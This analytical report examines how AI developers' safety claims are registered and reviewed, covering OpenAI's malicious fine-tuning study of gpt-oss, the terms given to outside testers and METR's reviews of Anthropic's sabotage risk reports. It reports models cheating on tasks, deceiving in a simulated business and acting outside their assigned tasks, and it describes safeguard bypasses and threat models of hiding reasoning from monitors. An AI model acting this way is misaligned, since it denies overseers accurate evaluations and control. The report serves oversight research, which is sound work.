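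One likely reason is that researchers often do not stick to their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes an analysis of 92 preregistered studies that led to published papers, of which only 15 had fully followed the plan. Registered Reports have two features that ordinary preregistration lacks, and both probably matter. A reviewer who has already read the plan checks the paper against it, and the journal cannot reject the paper for a dull result, which removes much of the temptation to depart from the plan.

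### The EU register of health claims

The European Union's register of nutrition and health claims is a closer model for AI than trial registers are, because it records claims rather than plans. Since 2007, companies have needed approval before printing a claim such as "calcium is necessary to maintain healthy teeth" on a food label. Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assess whether the company has properly defined the food, whether the effect is specific and beneficial, and whether human studies support it. The European Commission then decides, and publishes approved claims with their wording and conditions of use. For example, a company may say that vitamin B6 helps reduce tiredness only if the food contains enough vitamin B6.

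EU countries initially submitted over 44,000 health claims about food, which the Commission merged into 4,637, according to EFSA's *Health claims (art. 13)*. In January 2009 EFSA sent back more than 2,000 of them because they were vague or poorly described. It had assessed the evidence for 2,758 by mid-2011, and in May 2012 the Commission published a list of 222 permitted claims. NutraIngredients' *It’s official! There are 222 general function approved health claims* (2012) counted more than 1,500 rejections.

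None of the claims about plant products, or botanicals, that EFSA first assessed received a favorable opinion, largely for lack of human studies, and the Commission stopped the process. Botanical claims have been on hold ever since. The European Court of Auditors' *Food labelling in the EU* (2024) counts 2,078 of them, though EFSA's page gives 1,548. In April 2025, in a case about a saffron supplement that supposedly improved mood, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that companies may not advertise with such claims before the Commission has examined them, unless a transitional rule allows it. Many companies rely on that exception, so shoppers still see claims that no regulator has approved.

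Companies also break the rules on claims that regulators have dealt with. Barrow, Hoey and Verhagen (2026), in *The Prevalence and Compliance of Health Claims on Food Supplements*, checked 192 supplements from two Dublin shops and the shops' websites and found 2,604 health claims. About 81% of the claims in the shops and 76% of those online were on the authorized list, but only 59% and 49% met all the rules, which also cover wording, dose and mandatory information such as a reminder to eat a varied diet. Some of these failures are trivial, and two shops can't represent all of Europe. In earlier research that Barrow and colleagues cite, 90% to 94% of claims on dairy products, fruit drinks and teas in British supermarkets complied, while about 80% of the general health claims for supplements on Spanish radio were unauthorized.

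The auditors found that national inspectors concentrate on mandatory information, such as ingredients and allergens, and rarely check health claims. Labeling fines in Lithuania usually range from €16 to €600, and the average fine for shops and distributors in Belgium was €651. A supplement company could treat fines of this size as a small business expense. The register has probably removed many bad claims from ordinary food, but supplement sellers seem to have realized that few people check their claims.

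### AI registers and their gaps

A claims register for AI would be a dated public list of a developer's claims, each with its evidence, its limits and any later changes. There is no well-known example of an AI developer keeping one. Anthropic's dashboard of software vulnerabilities is similar, but it covers only one claim.

The registers that policy researchers have proposed mostly list models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments require developers to register their most capable models before public release. An entry would include the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, its security, and the methods and results of any evaluations. Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year and be fined a share of their turnover if they failed to comply. Businesses could use only registered models. The register would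 serve its purpose of helping a government find out which models exist and who is responsible for them. However, its entries would be largely confidential, and the design doesn't link the claims in a launch post to the tests behind them.

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* offers a template for examining individual claims. A reader records the claim, the model it covers, the evidence, the threshold, the safeguards, the remaining risk and how the developer will update it. The reader then scores the documentation and separately rates confidence in the evidence, because a well-organized document can rest on tests that outsiders can't see. These fields would suit a register, but the reader fills them in after publication, using only what the developer disclosed, so the template can't reveal a test that the developer ran and left out.

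Safety frameworks are partly a form of preregistration, since a developer names a threshold before it tests the next model. But the threshold does not have to specify the test, the number of attempts or the score that counts as crossing it. Developers can also revise it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated AI research. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026 and lists them with their dates, so readers can at least find out which rules applied when.

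### A usable entry

Here is an invented entry for a developer whose safeguards withstood all 300 attempts to get past them. As the earlier calculation showed, that result can support a claim that at most about 1% of attempts would succeed, but not a claim that the rate is lower still.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Dates | Plan: March 2. Testing: March 9 to 20. Result: March 23. |
| Claim, in the published words | "All 300 attempts to get past the model's safeguards against hacking requests failed. We are 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 similar attempts would succeed." |
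| Where it appears | System card and launch post |
| Model and safeguards | Model X, version 1.2, with the same filters as the public product |
| Test | 300 prompts, each with a different approach, one try each. An attempt succeeds if the model provides working attack code. |
| Planned analysis | Count every attempt and report the upper 95% limit on the success rate. |
| Result that would change the claim | Any success. A single one would raise the limit to about 1.6%. |
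| Result, with earlier rounds | Version 1.2: 0 successes in 300. Version 1.1: 4 successes in 300. |
| Limits | Testers worked in English for two weeks and did not share methods. The test cannot rule out success rates well below 1%. |
| Outside check | A security firm read all 300 transcripts and agreed with the count. |
| Changes | June 9: a researcher got past the safeguards with a method the testers had not tried. The developer added this to the claim. |

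The developer has to file the plan before testing and report earlier rounds. If attempts to bypass the safeguards have a true success rate of 1%, one round of 300 attempts has only about a 5% chance of producing no successes, but a developer that runs ten rounds has about a 40% chance of getting at least one such round to publish. Testing again after a real improvement to the safeguards is reasonable, but readers need to know how many rounds the developer ran.

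The register entry should include the published wording of a claim, because claims tend to get stronger as people repeat them. The Irish food authority lets companies rephrase an approved health claim if the new version means the same and is no stronger. The same rule would work for AI developers' marketing departments when they rephrase safety claims.

### Speed, secrets and vague entries

AI developers release models much faster than drug companies finish trials, and a full Registered Report for every claim would delay releases. Filing a plan is much quicker than having one reviewed. Testers have to decide what to measure anyway, and they can reuse most of the plan for the next model. Chambers and Tzavella also describe results-blind review, in which researchers already have their results but reviewers judge the methods without seeing them. This would let an AI developer start testing immediately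 while reviewers read the plan. But reviewers could no longer improve the test, and their review would not stop the developer from choosing which results to report, so the developer would still need to file a dated plan first.

Publishing some register entries would help attackers. A developer can't publish the exact prompts it uses to test for biological weapons, and future models might learn the answers if it did. Journals already allow researchers to register a plan under a temporary embargo. A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, as Anthropic did with its undisclosed bug reports, and reveal the text later or show it to an outside reviewer. But a hash doesn't prove there was only one plan, so a developer could file a cautious plan and an optimistic one, then reveal whichever fit the results. To prevent this, whoever runs the register should publish the number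 of sealed entries and set a date for opening each one.

Developers could also write entries so vague that almost any result would satisfy them, such as "we will assess cyber risk using appropriate methods". EFSA received thousands of claims that were too unclear to assess and sent them back. A register run by the developer has nobody to do that. An outside host could refuse any entry that does not name the model, the measure and the result that would change the claim. A clerk with no knowledge of AI could check for those three things. But a developer could still precisely describe an easy test, and judging whether a test is any good takes an expert.

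The most serious objection is that nobody would read the entries. Preregistration without review made no visible difference to psychologists' results, some of the world's best medical journals refused to print corrections based on the register entries for trials they had published, and Irish shops sell supplements with claims that anyone could look up. Checking is more manageable in AI because there are few leading developers. If one of them registered 50 claims with a new model and each took as long to check as the slowest trial in Goldacre's sample, checking them all would take 350 hours, or about nine weeks' work for one person. A small outside team could do that, or check a random sample within days of a release. The team would need a guaranteed place to publish its findings, because journals rejected 35 of the 58 letters that Goldacre's team sent them.

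## Review before publication: OpenAI's open-weight model study

In 2025, before it released the two gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outside experts to critique the method of a draft safety study. The study estimated how dangerous the models could become if people with harmful aims used them. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, retrain them and run them unsupervised, and OpenAI can't recall them.

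### The worst-case experiment

Developers often test whether a new model refuses dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that these tests are not enough for an open model, because attackers can retrain it to stop refusing. The OpenAI team therefore did the retraining itself, which it called malicious fine-tuning. It rewarded the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for complying with unsafe requests until the model almost never refused. For biology, it then trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist material. For cybersecurity, it used 264 hacking puzzles. The team imitated an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch.

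Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team mostly tested harmless proxies for that ability, such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and compared the results with those of human experts and o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged below High.

The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. In cybersecurity it scored below o3 on the hardest puzzles, and neither model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High level in either area, and OpenAI released the models in August 2025.

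### What the reviewers saw and recommended

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss names three reviewers: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities; SecureBio, the organization behind the virology test described earlier; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper and details of the training data, and questioned the researchers for an hour. The test transcripts they saw came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model that the team had retrained in a similar way. The reviewers therefore commented mainly on the method, before OpenAI had its final results for gpt-oss, much as reviewers of a Registered Report do. Unlike a journal's authors, OpenAI decided for itself which comments to accept.

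METR (2025) published its own account in October. OpenAI had asked for recommendations on drawing out the model's dangerous abilities or on extra tests, limited to changes it could make within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise or whether OpenAI had good reasons for where it set the High threshold.

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22, including several about ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in protocols. The older o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a flaw in that test could decide whether OpenAI treated a model as High.

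| METR's urgent recommendations | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Fixed a version that overestimated performance and reran all the models |
| Train the model on material more like ProtocolQA | Had o3 insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Published a plot for one biology test |
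| State the attacker's assumed skills, data and computing | Described them in the paper |
| Separate refusals from failures of ability | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

METR counted the first five as implemented and the last as partially addressed. In its model card, OpenAI listed the last as implemented too, saying it had "clarified the preparedness criteria". This may be why OpenAI, according to METR, counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's own table shows eight.

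METR brought up the criteria again after the paper came out. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept to them. METR suggested a compromise: a developer would update its thresholds regularly but show each version to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests that depend on it.

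OpenAI also published its reasons for declining three urgent recommendations. The first was to drop ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap. The second was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had already tried this on some tests and expected little gain from doing more. The third was a new way of comparing open models with closed ones that refuse some questions. OpenAI thought this would reveal little because closed models rarely refused the harmless questions it used as stand-ins for dangerous ones. These answers are sensible, and publishing them lets other experts object. OpenAI also gave the reviewers its reasons for declining other recommendations, but the model card doesn't include them.

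### How the published claims changed

The review improved the evidence. OpenAI added training on protocol errors, updated an old virology test and built a new test from 52 laboratory protocols that are not available online. A developer can make a model look safe by not trying hard to make it dangerous, and the extra training reduced that risk. The finding that gpt-oss still fell short of experts at spotting errors is more convincing because OpenAI had trained it for that task.

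Outsiders cannot tell whether the review also made the conclusions more cautious. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary. Its original text mentioned differences between the early draft and the published paper, but OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the mention. METR did so, disclosed the change in a footnote and said its conclusions were unaffected. The deleted passage was about METR's recommendation on the criteria for High, the only urgent recommendation that METR considered unfinished.

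The published paper is mostly careful. Wallace and colleagues write that the release may add a small amount of biological risk, warn that their results are noisy, and list ways in which they might have underestimated the model. But the abstract states that the retrained model "underperforms OpenAI o3", which fairly summarizes OpenAI's internal tests but not the four external tests run with SecureBio, where the two models performed about equally well on average. The difference matters because METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold.

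OpenAI also claimed that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. SecureBio had compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model at the time, and the retrained gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher. Two newer Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, appeared before OpenAI had finished. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them itself and found them competitive, so its claim depends heavily on a comparison that SecureBio did not run. The claim may well be right anyway, because the team had not retrained the rival models to be dangerous and so was probably underestimating them.

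OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) says that reviewers found important gaps "which were addressed" through the feedback process. A month earlier, METR had publicly reported that OpenAI had only partially addressed one of METR's urgent recommendations. OpenAI's account therefore slightly overstated how fully it had responded to the review.

### Checking the developer's work or testing independently

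The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes several leading developers, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In confirmation, assessors check how the developer tested its model and whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. They might rerun a test, review the method or examine the whole argument. In robustness assessment, they use their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, as the firm Gryphon Scientific did when it helped OpenAI write biology questions.

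The gpt-oss review was mainly confirmation, specifically a review of the method. SecureBio also tested the model, which gave OpenAI some independent evidence. OpenAI said it did not rely on independent tests alone because few outsiders have the computing power and expertise to retrain a large model this way. That seems fair, but the forum acknowledges that reviewing a method cannot catch mistakes that only appear when someone runs the test. For example, a reviewer might approve a sensible plan for 300 attacks on a model's safeguards without learning that the software crashed during half of them.

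Independent tests have the opposite weakness, because an outsider can show that a model is good at hacking without seeing the developer's claim that it is safe. The forum's review of the whole argument is best suited to catching overclaims, since assessors look for errors such as treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. METR later did something closer to this with Anthropic's risk reports.

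Such reviews are still rare. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute looked for independent reviews of developers' own dangerous-capability tests and found none mentioned for the main models of the nine companies it graded. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so it is not neutral, but its index records developers' published terms and survey answers in useful detail.

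### Outside tests in the developer's system card

Outside results more often reach the public as a few paragraphs in the developer's system card. The index gives these terms for models released up to spring 2026:

| Developer and model | Who pays the testers | Longest continuous access | Who writes the summary | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | OpenAI offers payment, but the US and UK government institutes take none | Two to three weeks | OpenAI, sometimes jointly with the tester | OpenAI |
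| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic | Anthropic can review and redact testers' own reports |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Two to three weeks | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Not stated | Not stated | Findings appear in Meta's own report | Not stated |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

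OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say payment never depends on the results. A tester that hopes to be hired again may still hesitate to write a damning report, but unpaid testing would leave the work to governments and well-funded nonprofits. OpenAI also gives testers, including those that take no fee, free use of its models.

Terms for outside testers can get worse from one model to the next. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that Google DeepMind had given a tester three to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, longer than anyone had with Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4, xAI reported giving unnamed testers more than five weeks of access and said they could publish after company review. The card for Grok 4.1 did not mention outside testing. The company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 in mid-2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, the watchdog group the Midas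 Project argued that SpaceXAI had failed to publish required transparency documents. Meta, by contrast, has disclosed more. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Llama 4, but Meta named eight outside organizations that worked on Muse Spark.

Two or three weeks may not be enough if the developer changes the product during the test. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI provided. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside red-teamers it had chosen had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. Readers of the card therefore had good outside evidence of the problem, but had to trust OpenAI and its red-teamers about the fix.

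Short summaries can also omit details needed to interpret a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside reports state which claim a test supports, exactly what the evaluators tested and what might have distorted the result. It describes how METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after METR found that the model had cheated on some of them. A summary with only the first number would have greatly exaggerated the model's ability. The playbook is also good advice for developers' own summaries, although it does not say who should approve an outside report.

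Developers do publish some unfavorable results. The UK institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, both examined the model described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the institute found that the model sometimes took actions outside its assigned task, including simulated attacks on software suppliers, even when its instructions stated the limits explicitly. OpenAI published that finding, but readers still can't see what the testers would have written if they hadn't needed the company's approval.

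### When review hides unwelcome findings

A developer may have good reasons to read an outsider's report before publication, such as keeping a working attack secret or correcting a factual mistake. Its contract may let it remove material (a redaction right) or block the report altogether (a publication veto). An excerpt OpenAI published from one of its contracts requires testers to get written approval before publishing research and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. That amounts to a veto over pre-launch results. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit its grounds for refusal. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The lawyers might plausibly have been checking for secrets, but communications staff usually work to protect a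 company's image.

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing economic research that showed AI in a bad light, including research on job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, had left the company in September, and at least one other member of his team had also left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that he wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Futurism's *Closed Book* paraphrased his complaint using "propaganda arm", a stronger phrase than the one eWeek quoted.

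Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that OpenAI was more than a research institution and should build solutions to the problems AI causes as well as raise those problems. That is a good reason to work on solutions, but a poor one for delaying a finding until a solution exists, since governments and workers may need the information sooner.

The allegation relies largely on anonymous sources and concerns economics research, so it does not show that OpenAI has suppressed a safety result. Gizmodo notes that Cunningham went on to work at METR, which has its own interest in freedom to publish. Still, the dispute shows how a review meant to prevent exaggeration could discourage researchers from reporting bad news. An economist who expects a paper on job losses to be held up in review may choose another topic, leaving no rejected draft to find.

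Outside testers have more protection because OpenAI lets them publish without its approval if they rerun their tests on the released model, so a veto may only delay a finding. This doesn't help if the result depended on special access, such as access to a version without safeguards. Testers can then disclose that the developer removed something, as METR did with gpt-oss. A contract could guarantee their right to disclose this and allow the developer to refuse approval only on specific grounds, such as security and trade secrets.

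## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, October 2025 to May 2026

OpenAI asked METR for advice on the method of one study. Anthropic went further and let METR publish a verdict on Anthropic's conclusions. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three reports in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR agreed with the main conclusion each time, but relied less on Anthropic's evidence with each review. In the third review, it wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion that METR believed.

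### How a review works

In each report, Anthropic states how high it thinks a risk is, which smaller claims that judgment depends on, and what evidence it has for each. METR reviews this argument rather than building its own assessment from scratch. It reads drafts and internal documents, including passages that Anthropic plans to withhold from the public, and sends back questions and objections. Anthropic can then revise its report before METR publishes its review.

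METR rates each major claim on whether Anthropic presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR believes the claim. Because the last two ratings are separate, METR can call a claim badly argued but probably true. It also grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's conclusion, a significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but does not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably overturn it. METR raised no critical issues in any of the three reviews.

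For the two sabotage reports, METR also assessed how much text Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were accurate, whether secrecy was worth the loss to the public, and whether the redacted text affected any of METR's disagreements. Readers therefore know that an outside reviewer has seen the redacted passages.

### The pilot report on sabotage

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), the company's first risk report, was a practice run for arguments that its safety framework would require for more capable models. It concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. Sabotage here means that an AI model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by tampering with safety research.

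They based this on claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide what it was doing during such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one interaction to the next. Their evidence included capability tests, an audit of the model's behavior in simulated situations, monitoring of its use inside the company, and experience with similar older models. They then examined nine ways sabotage might begin and explained why they thought each contributed little risk.

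Writing all this down was a useful check before any reviewer got involved. Bowman (2025) recalled in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. While doing it, the team found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, although it mattered for two or three of the nine routes to sabotage.

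Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, two members of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, wrote an internal review, which Anthropic published. Their team checked the facts and reanalyzed many of the results. They agreed with the report's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of its arguments. Insiders are more likely than outsiders to notice when a report misdescribes the company's systems, but they work for the company whose risks they are rating. METR read a draft of the internal review while conducting its own, so the two verdicts were not entirely independent.

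METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed, based on the evidence in the report, that the risk was very low, but METR had reservations about how strongly some of that evidence supported the conclusion. Anthropic had deliberately trained flawed models and shown that its auditors could detect the flaws. METR replied that these flaws were so broad and easy to trigger that detecting them was little evidence that the auditors could catch subtler ones. Anthropic had also treated the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR thought the two were almost unrelated.

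METR's most valuable finding concerned the effect of training on models' written reasoning. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic checked that text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down harmful thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out, and their absence then becomes weaker evidence of good behavior. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic answered that the training pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

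Anthropic revised parts of the report as a result. In the final version, Anthropic (2025) admits to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions, and says the work with METR sped up changes in how it trains models. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this proof that "The system works!" That seems fair for this one error. The post also cautions that Anthropic combined its evidence so loosely that it left plenty of room to disagree with its claims.

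An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems, though some of the published issues were new. In one of the remaining significant issues, METR suspected that Opus 4 might recognize a test without writing anything about it, which would make its good behavior in tests less reassuring.

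### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic had a more capable model and had promised a sabotage report for every new model that surpassed Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 again rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic argued that its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, that its tests had found no evidence of such goals, and that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide them from the tests. It also argued that the model's limited abilities would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under the company's safeguards.

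METR received the report on February 11, asked for clarification on more than two dozen points and sent its draft review two weeks later. Anthropic returned a revised report on March 3. METR then published separate reviews of the February and March versions, so that readers could see what Anthropic had originally written.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the overall rating but raised two major objections. One was that the tests of the model's goals might have missed something. METR's own measurements found 19 cases of cheating by Opus 4.6 and five by Opus 4.5, although it had not looked for them in exactly the same way. Outside researchers had also seen Opus 4.6 behave deceptively in a simulated business. These findings made METR suspect that Anthropic had missed other misbehavior, though they do not amount to a hidden plan. METR rated itself "uncertain"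 about whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from the tests.

METR also objected that Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could not do. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not trust to catch worrying new abilities.

Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant and six minor issues. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic traced bad goals mainly to one stage of training, when they might also come from others. In its review of the March version, METR fully accepted the claim about training. Both major objections remained because Anthropic could not resolve them by rewording a few paragraphs.

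Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems. The experiment tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and Anthropic said the published result probably overstated this ability. METR became slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

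METR (2026) says in its summary of the review that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR had not needed this kind of evidence in October, and Anthropic could not have provided it before releasing the model.

### The report on automated research

The third review covers one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February. That section is about the danger that AI models might take over research and development and make some fields advance very fast. Such rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries or, if the models had dangerous goals of their own, lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low", this time without adding that it was not negligible.

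Anthropic argued that the overall risk was low because Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating AI research, and because AI research, as the field Anthropic understood best, could serve as an early warning for other fields. In the summary table at the front of the report, Anthropic wrote instead that the model was "far from" full automation. A model can be some way short of a threshold without being far from it, so this is another case of a claim getting stronger in the version that most people read.

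Anthropic had once relied on tests of what models could do on their own, but Opus 4.6 and its predecessors did so well on most of them that the scores no longer ruled much out. The first step therefore depended mainly on the staff survey that METR had criticized in March. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

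Five of the 16 employees initially gave a worrying answer: three thought it was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

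While preparing its third review, METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five people had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic had counted this person's answer as a no. It explained that the person "was clearly answering something different", which may be a good reason to discard the answer rather than count it.

| Account of the survey | Employees who put the chance below 50% |
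|---|---|
| First answers | 11 of 16 |
| Anthropic's report, after follow-up | All 16 |
| METR's correction | 15 of 16, with no direct answer from the other |

Miscounting one answer barely changes how much the survey can prove, but METR still graded the error as a significant issue, and the survey was Anthropic's main evidence. The error was also very hard to detect. METR had seen the unredacted sabotage report and exchanged many messages with Anthropic before criticizing it in March for overstating the survey result. Even so, METR unknowingly repeated part of the overstatement by writing that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones.

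METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies deeper problems with the survey. The most serious is that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at zero, so fifteen such answers do not establish that the risk is very low.

The sample was also small, though METR considered this a minor issue. Even if the 16 had been randomly selected from Anthropic's researchers and had all said no, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. In fact, about 31% of the sample initially disagreed.

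METR thought the survey's wording might have nudged employees towards reassuring answers. The title named the threshold, and the introduction said the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling it in or out. The table containing the key question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees could easily work out which answer would be more convenient for the company.

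The follow-up was one-sided too, because Anthropic questioned only the five people whose answers suggested danger. METR worried that they might have felt pressure to back down, but after reading summaries of the conversations, it saw no reason to think the pressure was strong. Even without pressure, this procedure could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold, and nobody asked them.

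METR had also run randomized trials on how AI affects programmers' productivity, which made it doubt that people can judge such effects accurately in a survey. It was especially skeptical that employees who had spent little time with a new model could estimate the most it might do with better tools.

Other steps in the argument had weaknesses unrelated to the survey. Anthropic gave no explicit reason to expect dangerous automation to appear in AI research before it did in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was probably true but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between AI models and human experts in each field. It also noted that AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it. If models ran every experiment and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast.

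METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research independently in the fields that mattered, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating any of them. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it. METR found these helpful but insufficient without the outside evidence. METR (2026) says in the summary of its original review that it would probably disagree with the conclusion if it had only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

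METR gave Anthropic a list of its disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. It finished two versions of the review on April 27 and published them in May. The original covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it. The update accounts for two changes METR expected Anthropic to make, which were to disclose the missing answer and to restore the word "modest" to the description of the improvements employees had been asked to imagine. Without that word, Anthropic implied that its staff had ruled out more possibilities than they had.

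Those changes correct the description of the survey but can't make the survey itself more informative. For the next survey, METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an answer option such as "less than 1%" or a blank where respondents can enter any percentage.

### Correct conclusions without enough support

A statement can be an overclaim even if it turns out to be true, as with Anthropic's April announcement of "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities. The February claim about automated research is a clearer case because METR judged whether the conclusion was true separately from how well it was supported.

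Suppose a reader can't decide whether the chance of Opus 4.6 replacing an entry-level researcher is 1% or 40%. Well-informed employees would choose "below 50%" in both cases, so the survey result should not move the reader towards either number. METR's tests and the months of public use were better evidence, because a model close to automating research would probably have produced different results.

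Anthropic planned to publish a risk report every three to six months, each covering more capable models. A survey that can't distinguish 1% from 40% would have produced the same reassuring result for a considerably more dangerous model. Anyone who trusted the method because its result for Opus 4.6 was correct could be badly misled about that model's successor. METR's verdict did not cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a month before METR published its third review.

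A developer has to decide whether to release a model before it knows what will happen afterwards. Months without an incident can show that the decision turned out well, but not that the developer had good grounds for it at the time.

METR found the private examples of the model's mistakes more convincing than the survey. Anthropic could reasonably respond that its researchers worked with Opus 4.6 every day and knew its weaknesses better than any survey could convey. They may well have had good reasons for their confidence, but outsiders can't check their impressions. Publishing more of the examples, with the sensitive details removed, would have made the same conclusion easier to believe.

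### What METR had to take on trust

When the pilot review came out, METR acknowledged that it had assumed Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its checklist. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR interviewed only one before publication. That person's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's answers. A single interview is a weak check on answers from a company with many teams, especially since Anthropic had already given one wrong answer, apparently by accident.

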